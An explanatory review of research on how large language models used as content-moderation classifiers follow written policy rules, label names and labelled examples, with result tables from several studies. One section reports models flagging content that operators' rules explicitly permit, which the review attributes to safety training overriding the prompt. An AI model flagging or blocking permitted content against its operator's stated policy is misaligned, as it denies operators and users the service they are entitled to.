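# Labelled examples and written rules in prompts for policy classification

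## The parts of a policy prompt

Policy classification means sorting posts, messages or requests according to rules that an organisation sets for its own service. For example, a social network separates the posts it permits from those it removes, and a company with a customer chatbot separates the requests the chatbot may answer from those it should decline. The software that does the sorting is called a classifier, and its output for each item is called a label. A growing number of operators (the people or organisations that deploy a classifier) now use a large language model as the classifier. A large language model is a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The operator writes a policy prompt, which describes in ordinary language how to classify items, and adds the item to the end, and the model continues the text with a label.

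*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gave the approach its name. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that content C violates a policy P. The prompt is a single string, q = concat(instruction, policy, content), and the model assigns a probability P(y = 1 | q) to the label that marks a violation. The operator then compares that probability with a threshold. Anything the operator wants the model to know about the policy must be in q, where it can be written as a general rule, a set of decided cases, or both.

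### Prompting instead of training

In the older method, policy specialists write guidelines based on the same policy, human annotators apply them to thousands of items, and engineers train a model on the results, adjusting its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until its labels match the annotators'. A classifier trained this way never receives the policy itself, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its announcement of a freely downloadable model for policy classification. The classifier has to infer the policy from what the items marked unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the operator changes the policy, some of the old labels become wrong and engineers have to start the training again, whereas with a policy prompt the operator only edits a paragraph.

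OpenAI recommends prompting when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, the operator has too few samples to train on, or a good, explained label matters more than a fast one. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, reports that his company, Zentropi, used real posts from X to produce a working labeller for requests to undress or sexualise real people in about an hour. Willner sells this kind of tool. He had not tried the labeller on a second dataset, where he expected it to do somewhat worse, but he says an operator can revise the policy text when errors turn up.

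Meta shifted roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025 and plans to exceed 90 percent for some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Meta also trains those models on past decisions by human reviewers, so its system combines the two methods.

Prompting has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It also says the model is slow and expensive enough to run that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send to a larger model. Prompted classification may be getting faster. *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays the company Musubi's claim that its small model PolicyLM-1.7B applies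 a plain-English policy in under 50 milliseconds.

Reliability is a harder problem, because minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can change the decision on identical content. *Case as Judge* (2026) treats this as an obstacle to consistent enforcement. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt cannot guarantee a model's behaviour, partly because the developer's instructions usually take priority over the operator's prompt, so a rule that looks firm is only one more instruction among others. They conclude that such models should only assist human moderators.

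### What goes into the prompt

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the open-source safety organisation ROOST, divides a policy prompt into four sections. The instruction specifies the model's task and the format of its answer. Definitions explain the key terms. Criteria describe which content violates the policy and which does not. Examples come last, and in the template they are four to six short samples, each labelled 0 or 1.

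Dividing the prompt into five parts makes it easier to compare rules with examples. The instruction stays as it is. The definitions and criteria together make up the rule text, since both state in general terms what each label covers. The labelled examples are sample inputs with the operator's labels attached. The input is the new item, which OpenAI has operators send as a separate message after the policy. The fifth part is the label names, the words or symbols the model must output. A 0 or a 1 means little by itself, but a word such as FLAG or "protest" has associations from the model's training that can bias the model towards a label regardless of what the operator has written. OpenAI's template uses digits, while its sample spam policy uses VALID for permitted content and INVALID for spam.

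OpenAI wants the examples to be "near the decision boundary", with some on each side, and compares the whole prompt to a policy document combined with training examples. In a sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers, "Where can I buy Benadryl?" gets the label for allowed content, and "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?" gets the label for facilitating harm. (The challenge is a viral dare to overdose on the drug.) The two questions differ only in the stated purpose. The rule text already mentions links to materials "when user intent is present", and the examples show that a brief mention of the challenge is enough to count as intent.

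Policy length is another reason for operators to use examples. Based on early testing, OpenAI recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), although the model can give reasonable output with policies of around 10,000. Real policies are far longer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky's moderation policy has 3,014 words, X's 9,412, TikTok's 10,643 and Meta's 26,298. An operator who cuts such a document to a page must drop most of its definitions and exceptions, and a few well-chosen examples can keep some of them in little space.

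Other products give examples a narrower role. In Amazon's Bedrock service, an operator can block a topic by supplying a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and up to five sample phrases. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives "Investment Advice" as an example of a name and "Should I invest in gold?" as a sample phrase. Samples can only show content to block, and AWS tells operators to keep exceptions out of the definition. An operator can therefore use a sample to suggest that a topic is wider than its definition, but has no direct way to show that it is narrower.

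A model's ability to use the examples in a prompt is called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied it in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They gave the model an instruction, some worked demonstrations, or both, and it continued the pattern for a new item while its weights stayed fixed. They called a prompt zero-shot if it had no demonstrations, one-shot if it had one, and few-shot if it had several, typically 10 to 100. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, typically takes thousands of labelled examples or more. In the notation of *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), the model draws its answer from the distribution P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x), where each xᵢ is a sample input, yᵢ is its label and x is the new input. In a policy prompt, the rule text is also to the right of the bar. The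 model conditions on all of it as text, and the formula does not rank rules above examples. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

### The fitness company's prompt

Suppose a fitness company wants its chatbot to answer questions about exercise but not about medicine. The policy prompt is very short.

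| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Classify the message. Answer with one word. |
| Rule text | "Flag any request for medical advice." |
| Label names | FLAG, ALLOW |
| Labelled examples | "How much ibuprofen can I take?": FLAG |
| | "Is it safe to run with a sore knee?": ALLOW |
| Input | "Which stretches help a stiff back?" |

The ibuprofen example agrees with the written rule. A question about a drug's dose is a request for medical advice on any ordinary reading, and the company has labelled it FLAG. If a customer asks how many antihistamines to take before a race, the rule and the example both support FLAG.

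The knee example fits less well. Someone with a painful joint wants to know whether an activity will make it worse, which is the sort of question people ask a doctor or physiotherapist. If that counts as medical advice, the rule text conflicts with the company's label, because the rule calls for FLAG and the label is ALLOW. The conflict would also affect inputs that aren't in the prompt, such as "Is it safe to run with a sore ankle?", where the rule text supports FLAG and the nearest example supports ALLOW.

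The question about a stiff back mentions a complaint and asks for a remedy, but the remedy is a stretch, which is ordinary business for a fitness company. The rule text does not define "medical advice", so it leaves a gap here. The examples may help fill it, since the question is more like the one about the knee than the one about ibuprofen. However, whether the case is a gap or a conflict depends on how the rule is read. A reader who takes "medical advice" to cover every question about bodily discomfort will find a conflict here too, while a reader who limits it to drugs and diagnoses will find agreement on ALLOW.

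The prompt also gives the model no way to determine why the knee question is labelled ALLOW. An employee may have made a mistake, in which case the example should be ignored and the stiff-back question decided from the rule text alone. The company may consider questions about sore knees medical advice but have chosen to answer them anyway. The stiff-back question then depends on whether that exception covers only running, exercise with minor aches, or stretches as well. Or the label may indicate that by "medical advice" the company means something like medication and diagnosis, so that the rule never covered either question.

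A doubtful label affects a trained classifier less. Palla and colleagues point out that a large training set contains enough labels to offset an annotator's occasional misunderstanding. The fitness prompt has only two examples, so one doubtful label is half of them.

OpenAI advises operators to state which policy takes precedence when two conflict, and which violation takes precedence when content breaks several rules. It gives no such advice for an example that departs from the rule it is meant to illustrate. Its own sample spam policy contains a mild case: the definition of spam includes "low-value promotional content", yet "This tool changes lives" is listed as a permitted example. Unlike the fitness company's prompt, the sample has a heading explaining that permitted content "may look spammy but could be legitimate", so the example is more likely a deliberate exception or a hint than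 a mistake.

### Scoring a classifier

Studies of classifiers often report precision, recall and F1. Google's teaching material on machine learning defines precision as the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that the classifier caught. F1 combines the two as 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall), the formula on the *sklearn.metrics.f1_score* page of the documentation for the software library scikit-learn. Suppose 1,000 messages reach the fitness chatbot and 20 of them ask for medical advice. The classifier flags 25 messages, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, its recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67. Its accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 98.5 percent, only slightly higher than the 98 percent that a classifier would score by never flagging anything.

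Accuracy misleads here because FLAG is the correct label for only 2 percent of the traffic. Real traffic can have a similarly low rate: when Majumdar and colleagues had people review 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, the reviewers judged 2.7 percent of them unsafe. Bluesky's deployed moderation system had flagged only 12 percent of those unsafe posts and none of the others, so its precision was 1.00 but its F1 was 0.22.

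All of these scores depend on a list of correct labels, and the fitness prompt shows how much changing those labels can change a score. Suppose the ten messages that the classifier wrongly flagged were all questions like the one about the stiff back, and that no other such questions arrived. If the company decides that these were requests for medical advice after all, there are 30 messages to catch, and the classifier has caught 25 of them with no false alarms. Its F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.91, although its outputs are the same.

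A high score also does not show how the model chose its labels. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separate three sources of guidance: the label names, the written definitions and the labelled demonstrations. They observe that all three ordinarily imply the same answer. A model that answers FLAG to a question about ibuprofen may be applying the rule, copying the example or following an association between drugs and the word "flag". To find out which, a researcher has to make the sources imply different answers.

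## How far models follow the written rule

A policy prompt without labelled examples still guides the model through the rule text and the associations of the label names. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, in a paper that Mishra and colleagues cite, use the term "internalized priors" for what a model brings to an annotation task from its training. These priors may favour either the rule text or the examples when the two conflict, so it helps to know how far a model follows the rule over its priors when the prompt has no examples.

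A written definition can change a decision. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, begins with a prompt that lists only category names, including "Specialized Advice". With this prompt, Claude does not flag the comment "It is a great time to invest in gold!" Anthropic then adds a definition of the category that mentions guidance on investments, and Claude flags the same comment. But "Specialized Advice" is a vague name, with little ordinary meaning for the definition to contradict. A definition that does contradict the ordinary meaning of its label name is a harder test.

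### Swapping and corrupting definitions

The fitness company could run such a test on its own prompt. It would keep the names FLAG and ALLOW but swap their definitions, so that FLAG covers ordinary questions about exercise and ALLOW covers requests for medical advice. Each is now a reassigned definition, with the same wording but a different name. The company would then remove the examples and send the ibuprofen question. A model that follows the written definitions would answer ALLOW, while one that relies on the usual meanings of the names would answer FLAG. The model's definition adherence is the share of its answers, over many messages, that match the supplied definitions.

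A researcher can also make a definition false without moving it to another name. If the answers stay the same, the model was probably not using the definition. If accuracy falls, the model may have followed the false definition, or its answers may just have become more erratic. Swapping definitions between names separates these possibilities better, because the researcher can predict which wrong answer a model will give if it follows the definitions. The names can also be replaced with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, which removes their associations so that only the definitions convey what the labels mean.

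The meaning of a published swap-test score depends on how the researcher marked the answers. A high score means that the model followed the swapped definitions if the researcher marked answers against those definitions, but that it ignored the swap if the researcher used the original labels.

### Four models on four tasks

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, ran both kinds of test on GPT-4, LLaMA-3, Mistral-7B and Phi-3, a small model with 3.8 billion weights. They used four datasets:

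- In e-SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence must be true given the first ("entailment"), cannot be true ("contradiction") or might be true ("neutral").
- In WELLXPLAIN, it sorts posts about mental health into four aspects of well-being, such as "physical" and "social".
- In HATEXPLAIN, it labels posts as hate speech, offensive or normal.
- In WICE, it checks claims against evidence.

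The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct labels, 0 is chance, and a negative number is worse than chance. The table gives each model's score with the correct definitions, then its average score over every possible wrong assignment of definitions to names.

| Model | e-SNLI | WELLXPLAIN | HATEXPLAIN | WICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
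| LLaMA-3 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

Mohammadi and colleagues treat a fall in scores as evidence that a model relies on the definitions, which implies that they marked answers against the original labels. They conclude that models "heavily rely" on the definitions, but also write that models often default to their internal representations. It is unclear how large a fall complete reliance would produce.

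The rate at which GPT-4 followed swapped definitions on e-SNLI can be estimated because the sample had 500 items for each of the three labels. Three definitions can be assigned to three names in six ways, five of which are wrong. In three of the five, one name keeps its own definition and the other two are exchanged. A model that classified perfectly by the supplied definitions would then match the original label on a third of the items, which is chance, so its MCC would be 0. In the other two arrangements, every name has the wrong definition, so the model would never match the original label and its MCC would be −0.5. The average over the five is −0.2. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with correct definitions, and scaling −0.2 by that score gives about −0.17 as its expected average if it always followed the swapped definitions. Its actual average was 0.74, so it can have followed them in only about a tenth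 of its answers. On WELLXPLAIN, where always following them would give a score just below zero, the same reasoning suggests that GPT-4 did so about half the time.

The corrupted definitions gave equally uneven results. In one version, Mohammadi and colleagues told the models that "contradiction" means the second sentence must be true whenever the first is. LLaMA-3's e-SNLI score fell from 0.36 with correct definitions to 0.08 with false ones, while Phi-3's hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.22. GPT-4 declined to answer when the e-SNLI definitions were plainly false. When they were only slightly false (for example, entailment as "possibly" rather than necessarily true), it answered and scored 0.83, the same as with the correct ones. If an operator deliberately drafts a slightly unusual boundary, a model might likewise apply the usual one instead. GPT-4 responded more to changes in the definitions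 on HATEXPLAIN, where it scored 0.31 with false definitions, 0.36 with slightly false ones and 0.44 with correct ones.

Correct definitions did not always help either. Adding expert-written definitions to a prompt that had none lowered all four models' scores on e-SNLI, from 0.86 to 0.80 for GPT-4 and from 0.57 to 0.32 for Mistral-7B, but raised all four on HATEXPLAIN. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that a definition interferes when a model already understands a task well and helps when it understands the task poorly.

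When GPT-4 received definitions and a few examples for HATEXPLAIN, the overlap between its explanations and those written by people rose from 0.05 to 0.31, but its classification score fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30. An explanation that sounds like the policy is therefore weak evidence that the model used the policy to choose the label.

### Codebooks in political science

Whether a model follows the written definition matters to political scientists because two projects may define the same word differently. They classify news reports and party programmes with a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives instructions for borderline cases. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) points out that one American project counts rallies in support of a person as protests, while another widely used scheme excludes them. A model that applies its own idea of a protest would give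 both projects the same data.

Halterman and Keith tested open models of 7 to 12 billion weights on three real codebooks. One sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, another sorts American protest events into 8, and the third sorts sentences from party manifestos into 142. The Pakistani codebook is a good test because it departs from ordinary usage. For example, it reserves RIOT for violence that does not involve state forces (with an exception for repeated clashes). If a mob attacks police officers who have raided a gambling den, the correct label is therefore VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION, although most people would call it a riot.

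The researchers started with simple checks that need no hand-labelled data. Three of the four models could return valid labels, match a definition copied from the codebook to its name, and label the codebook's own examples. These checks only require a model to find text in the prompt. All four models changed some answers when the categories were in a different order, although the order doesn't affect their meaning.

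Halterman and Keith then used labelled data from the Pakistani project to test Mistral-7B and Llama-8B more severely. In one test, they added a note to the codebook saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly with both additions, with each one alone, and with neither. Both models did poorly. The scoring is strict, since a model that misclassifies the original document fails however it handles the additions. They also replaced the label names with neutral ones and, separately, swapped the names among the definitions. Both changes lowered performance, which indicates that the models were relying on the names.

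Mistral-7B's individual errors fit this account. The manifesto codebook excludes education from WELFARE_POSITIVE, yet the model gave that label to a sentence supporting more money for education. It labelled a protest report RALLY when the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence, although the event met the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Halterman and Keith then removed parts of the Pakistani codebook one after another. Most removals lowered the score, but Mistral-7B did better with the label names alone than with the names and their one-sentence definitions. Halterman and Keith warn against generalising from one codebook and one model.

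Overall, the models were not accurate enough to replace human coders. The best F1 scores, weighted by category size, were 0.57 for the Pakistani codebook, 0.65 for American protests and 0.21 for manifestos.

### Longer and better organised rules

Writing the rules in more detail can help, but not on every dataset. Halterman and Keith reorganised each codebook so that every category had a label, a short definition, clarifications of what it includes and excludes, and sometimes examples. Compared with the original documents, the new versions raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.44 to 0.53 on the Pakistani data and from 0.51 to 0.65 on the protest data. The manifesto scores hardly changed.

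*Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from a study in which models coded Swedish policy documents for the roles assigned to fathers. The models did best when given what a human coder would get, an exhaustive codebook and several coded examples. Some models then matched or outperformed human coders. Because the recommended prompt combines the codebook with examples, the result does not show how much the codebook contributed on its own.

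Mohammadi and colleagues tailored the definitions to each input instead of lengthening them. They retrieved the most similar training examples for every label and had the model write new definitions from them. On WELLXPLAIN, these definitions worked better than the fixed expert definitions for all four models, and LLaMA-3's score rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The gain is hard to attribute to the rule text itself, because the new definitions were summaries of labelled examples. The technique also did not help consistently on HATEXPLAIN.

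### Why some studies find stronger reliance than others

Familiarity with the task explains part of the variation. When Mohammadi and colleagues swapped definitions, GPT-4 lost about a tenth of its score on e-SNLI, a general language task, and half on WELLXPLAIN, a specialised one. A definition is more useful to a model that has learned little about what "intellectual and vocational" well-being covers. However, GPT-4 also lost half its score on WICE, where, as in e-SNLI, the model judges whether one text supports another. Low scores also complicate the comparison. Mistral-7B scored 0.05 on HATEXPLAIN with or without the swap, but that is barely better than chance, so the score had little room to fall whether or not the model used the definitions.

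Informative label names seem to matter at least as much as the familiarity of the task. The Pakistani categories were presumably unfamiliar as a set, but RIOT and ASSASSINATION are ordinary words, and the models used their ordinary meanings. This would also explain the e-SNLI result, since "entailment" and "contradiction" have settled meanings in a very common language-model task. None of these studies varied task familiarity and label informativeness separately, so the two explanations cannot be fully separated. For an operator, neutral names remove a source of bias, but in Halterman and Keith's test they also removed information that the small models were using to get answers right.

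Model size is a weaker explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues say that smaller models are generally more sensitive to definitions, and Phi-3, the smallest, lost about two-thirds of its score on both WELLXPLAIN and HATEXPLAIN after the swap. But on e-SNLI it lost almost nothing, and proportionally less than GPT-4. Mistral-7B was less affected than GPT-4 on all four tasks. The losses don't consistently follow model size, and the comparison covers only four models, which also differ in their training.

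### Rules that oppose a model's safety training

Developers train most commercial models to avoid harmful content, and this training can make a model's flags differ from what the operator wants. Anthropic has warned customers in its moderation guide that Claude may moderate particularly dangerous content regardless of the prompt. The guide's example is an adult website that finds Claude still flags explicit posts, even though the prompt tells it not to. The warning appeared in an English edition from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it is also in the Indonesian edition, *Moderasi konten*, which gives prices for the later Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not say how often this happens.

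In *GMP*, a content moderation benchmark, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far each of more than 20 models follows the written rule. They collected 2,000 posts and wrote four sets of rules for different settings, so a post can be a violation in one setting and acceptable in another. The prompt states that speech is permitted by default and that the model must not invent new prohibitions. The scores below are averages for the six models whose results the paper breaks down in full, tested without labelled examples in the prompt.

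| Setting | What the rules forbid | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | All insults, all immoral behaviour, hate based on nationality or sexual orientation | 0.76 |
| News livestream comments | Hate based on nationality, sexual orientation or religion, discrimination by social class, all immoral behaviour | 0.60 |
| Esports live chat | Hate based on sexual orientation or religion, insults about gender, discrimination by disability | 0.51 |
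| Coding discussion | All hate, prejudice about gender or nationality, insults about appearance | 0.45 |

Dong and colleagues attribute the poor results in esports chat to safety training. The rules there permit most insults, but the researchers argue that offensive words lead a model to flag a post even when the rules allow it. In one such case, GPT-4o mini flagged an abusive comment on the mistaken grounds that the rules did not permit insults, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied the permission correctly to the same comment.

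The scores are less conclusive than the examples. Dong and colleagues note that GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 for shopping reviews and only 0.51 for esports chat. But the shopping rules forbid all insults, the most common offence in the data, so many more posts violate the shopping rules than the esports rules. Precision tends to fall when violations are rarer, even if a model applies both sets of rules equally well. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 20 percent of acceptable posts. If 1,000 of the 2,000 posts are violations, its precision is 800/1,000, or 0.80. If only 400 are, its precision is 320/640, or 0.50. To measure resistance to the rules better, researchers could give a model the same insulting posts under a rule that forbids insults and under one that permits them, and count how many decisions change.

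All six models did worst on the coding forum, which also complicates the explanation. Its rules permit ordinary insults, so safety training may be partly responsible. But the rules also forbid prejudice about nationality while allowing discrimination by nationality, a distinction that would be difficult even for a model without safety training. The correct answers are also in some doubt, because most came from a committee of three language models that were themselves among those tested. Human experts decided the cases where all three disagreed.

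Asking a model to reason at length before answering had mixed effects. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 across the four settings rose from 0.60 to 0.65, while GLM-4.5's fell from 0.57 to 0.55. Dong and colleagues recommend turning reasoning off, but they base this less on these scores than on a separate task, in which models had to list every offence in a post under fixed rules, and on response time, since DeepSeek took about seven times as long to answer with reasoning on.

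Two labelled examples raised the six models' average F1 from 0.58 to 0.61. The gain was 0.07 for the coding forum and almost nothing for shopping reviews. Each example came with its own rules. One was an insult, acceptable because the rules permitted general insults, and the other was a post that broke a rule against discrimination. The examples therefore showed how to apply a set of permissions, but not which posts the coding forum allowed.

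The models tested are no longer new. The most recent Claude model in the benchmark is Sonnet 4, while Anthropic's current moderation guide lists prices for Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5. Dong and colleagues also excluded two models that would have done worse, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, because they so often returned no usable answer. The smaller model failed to classify about 94 percent of posts under three of the four rule sets. For an operator, this is a different failure from ignoring the rule, because the post gets no label.

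### Models trained to apply a supplied policy

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard by training those two open models further to reason from whatever policy the operator provides. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the results on an internal test. Each prompt contained several policies, and the model had to classify the input under each one. OpenAI's measure, multi-policy accuracy, is the share of inputs for which all the labels matched the reference labels.

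| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

A model that scores 46.3 percent may still apply each individual policy correctly most of the time. If a prompt contained five policies and errors on each were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on a single policy would get all five right on about 46 percent of inputs. Under the same assumptions, gpt-oss-120b's score of 32.5 percent corresponds to about 80 percent on each policy. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, and errors on related policies probably occur together, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small differences in accuracy on each policy add up.

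The further training raised the larger model's score by almost 14 points, while the two base models differ by less than half a point, although one is six times the size of the other. Training for the task evidently matters more here than size, and Mohammadi and colleagues also found no clear effect of size. The further training helps less on simpler tests. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has an F1 of 82.9 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for its base model. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, the scores are 79.3 and 76.7 percent.

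Halterman and Keith obtained a larger improvement by training Mistral-7B on the Pakistani codebook together with about 21,000 human-labelled reports from the same task, which raised its F1 from 0.53 to 0.82. The model may have learned to follow the codebook more closely, or it may have learned the coders' habits from their labels and rely little on the codebook. When a model is trained for only one policy, researchers can't tell which happened unless they then change the definitions. OpenAI's test comes closer to what an operator with a new policy needs, but OpenAI wrote the policies, supplied the reference labels and trained the models, and none of its comparisons swaps a definition or reverses a rule.

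## What happens when example labels contradict the rule

### What a labelled example conveys

The fitness company's prompt contains the labelled example "How much ibuprofen can I take?": FLAG. A model can learn from this line that FLAG is a possible answer, that an answer is a single word after a message, that customers write short, informal questions, and that this question gets FLAG. A set of examples can also suggest a base rate. If nine out of ten examples are labelled FLAG, the prompt looks like a record of a service where most messages break the rules.

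*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) divides the information in examples into the label space, the format, the distribution of the input text and the input-label mapping. It does not list the base rate separately. Only the mapping, which links a particular input to its label, can contradict the rule text outright, but the label space and the base rate can also cause wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the examples had a balanced mix of labels. Including one dog among the eight examples raised the rate for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, from 0 to 42 percent.

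Liu also replaced the labels with nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". Four models then gave 42 to 67 percent of their probability to the nonsense words and less than 0.2 percent to "dog", as if the examples had listed every permitted answer.

The effect is probably weaker in an operator's prompt. Liu's prompts had no rule text, and the six models had not gone through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to carry out written requests. When Liu tested an instruction-tuned Llama model with its normal chat formatting, the gap between one-sided and balanced examples shrank to 18 points. Showing only violations may still make a model flag too much.

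### Random labels and flipped labels

Early experiments suggested that wrong labels hardly matter. Min and colleagues tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in each prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by 0 to 5 points. Scores fell more when they replaced the sample inputs with unrelated sentences (3 to 16 points in most set-ups) or the labels with random English words (5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way). Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly help a model recognise a task it has already learned in training, one of the two possibilities Brown and colleagues had left open.

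However, random labels are only a mild contradiction. On a task with two labels, about half of them will be correct by chance, so the examples carry no information about the mapping rather than false information. The averages also hide some large losses. GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. When every label was wrong, it lost nearly 10 points across several classification tasks. Min and colleagues acknowledge later work by Kim and colleagues, who found that consistently negated labels lower performance substantially.

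Flipping every label is a harder test because the examples then consistently contradict the label names. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed models positive film reviews labelled "negative" and vice versa, and flipped the labels in other two-label tasks. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50 percent. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent; reversing all its original answers, as the examples implied, would have brought it to 9.7. Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in training if the examples contradict it.

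Instruction tuning weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels. With flipped labels in the examples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31 percent, while that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning from examples with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". It could therefore learn a new mapping, but had trouble following one that contradicted the ordinary meaning of the label names. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a partial remedy, training models on examples labelled with arbitrary symbols. Models trained this way followed flipped labels on some datasets, whereas instruction-tuned models had failed on all of them.

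Later work complicated the claim about size. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the inverted label for about 52 percent of reviews, which is close to chance. The paper also reports that the models never overrode a label's meaning, but its measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the inverted one, which no answer can do on a two-label task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, found that models with just over a billion weights could learn swapped labels, such as "non-hate" for hateful posts.

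The task and the number of examples also matter. The model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) needed substantially more examples to flip sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a task where a model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Examples alone worked badly, and fine-tuning worked much better.

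Min et al. and Wei et al. used prompts with examples but no written definitions, so their experiments tested conflicts between the examples and what the model learned in training. An operator's prompt also has rule text, which can agree with the examples, with the label names, or with neither.

### Reassigned definitions without examples

Mishra and colleagues ran the most complete test of all three sources. They used Halterman and Keith's three collections, keeping 8 categories for American protests, 12 for political violence in Pakistan and 49 for party manifestos.

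Mishra and colleagues first tested definitions alone. They gave every definition in a codebook the name of a different category and asked Mistral-7B to classify 1,000 documents from each collection, then repeated this with ten different rearrangements. An answer could match the label the supplied definition called for, the label human coders had originally given, another valid label, or no valid label. The table shows the average percentage of answers in each group.

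| Collection | Supplied definition | Original label | Another label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Party manifestos | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

Even with a correct codebook, Mistral-7B's F1 on these collections was only 0.64, 0.55 and 0.42, so its definition adherence could not have reached 100 percent. If it had followed the rearranged definitions as well as the correct ones, it would have scored about the same. The measured adherence is still very low. A model that picked labels at random would match the supplied definition 12.5 percent of the time with 8 categories, 8.3 percent with 12 and 2 percent with 49. On the protest articles, Mistral-7B did slightly worse than chance.

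The model failed differently on the Pakistani reports than on the protest articles. Rearranging the definitions for the Pakistani reports stopped the model from keeping to the original labels, but about two-thirds of its answers matched neither the original mapping nor the rearranged one.

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better. Tested on 200 documents per collection with a single rearrangement, it followed the supplied definitions 24.5 percent of the time for both protests and Pakistani violence, but never for manifestos. It gave the original label about half the time on all three collections. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He and Brandt, 2026) also reports low performance with reassigned label names in a codebook for events between political actors.

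### Training on past decisions

Halterman and Keith's training experiment left open whether Mistral-7B had learned to use the codebook or the coders' habits. Mishra and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection and then rearranging the definitions. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

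Fine-tuning made both models better at reproducing the coders' decisions but generally no better at applying a different set of definitions. Agreement with the original labels rose for both models on all three collections, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. Definition adherence fell by 3 to 4 points for both models on the protest articles and showed no reliable change in three of the other four cases. It rose only for Llama on the manifestos, by 2 points, which was less than the rise in agreement with the original labels. With the ordinary codebook, both models' F1 improved on every collection.

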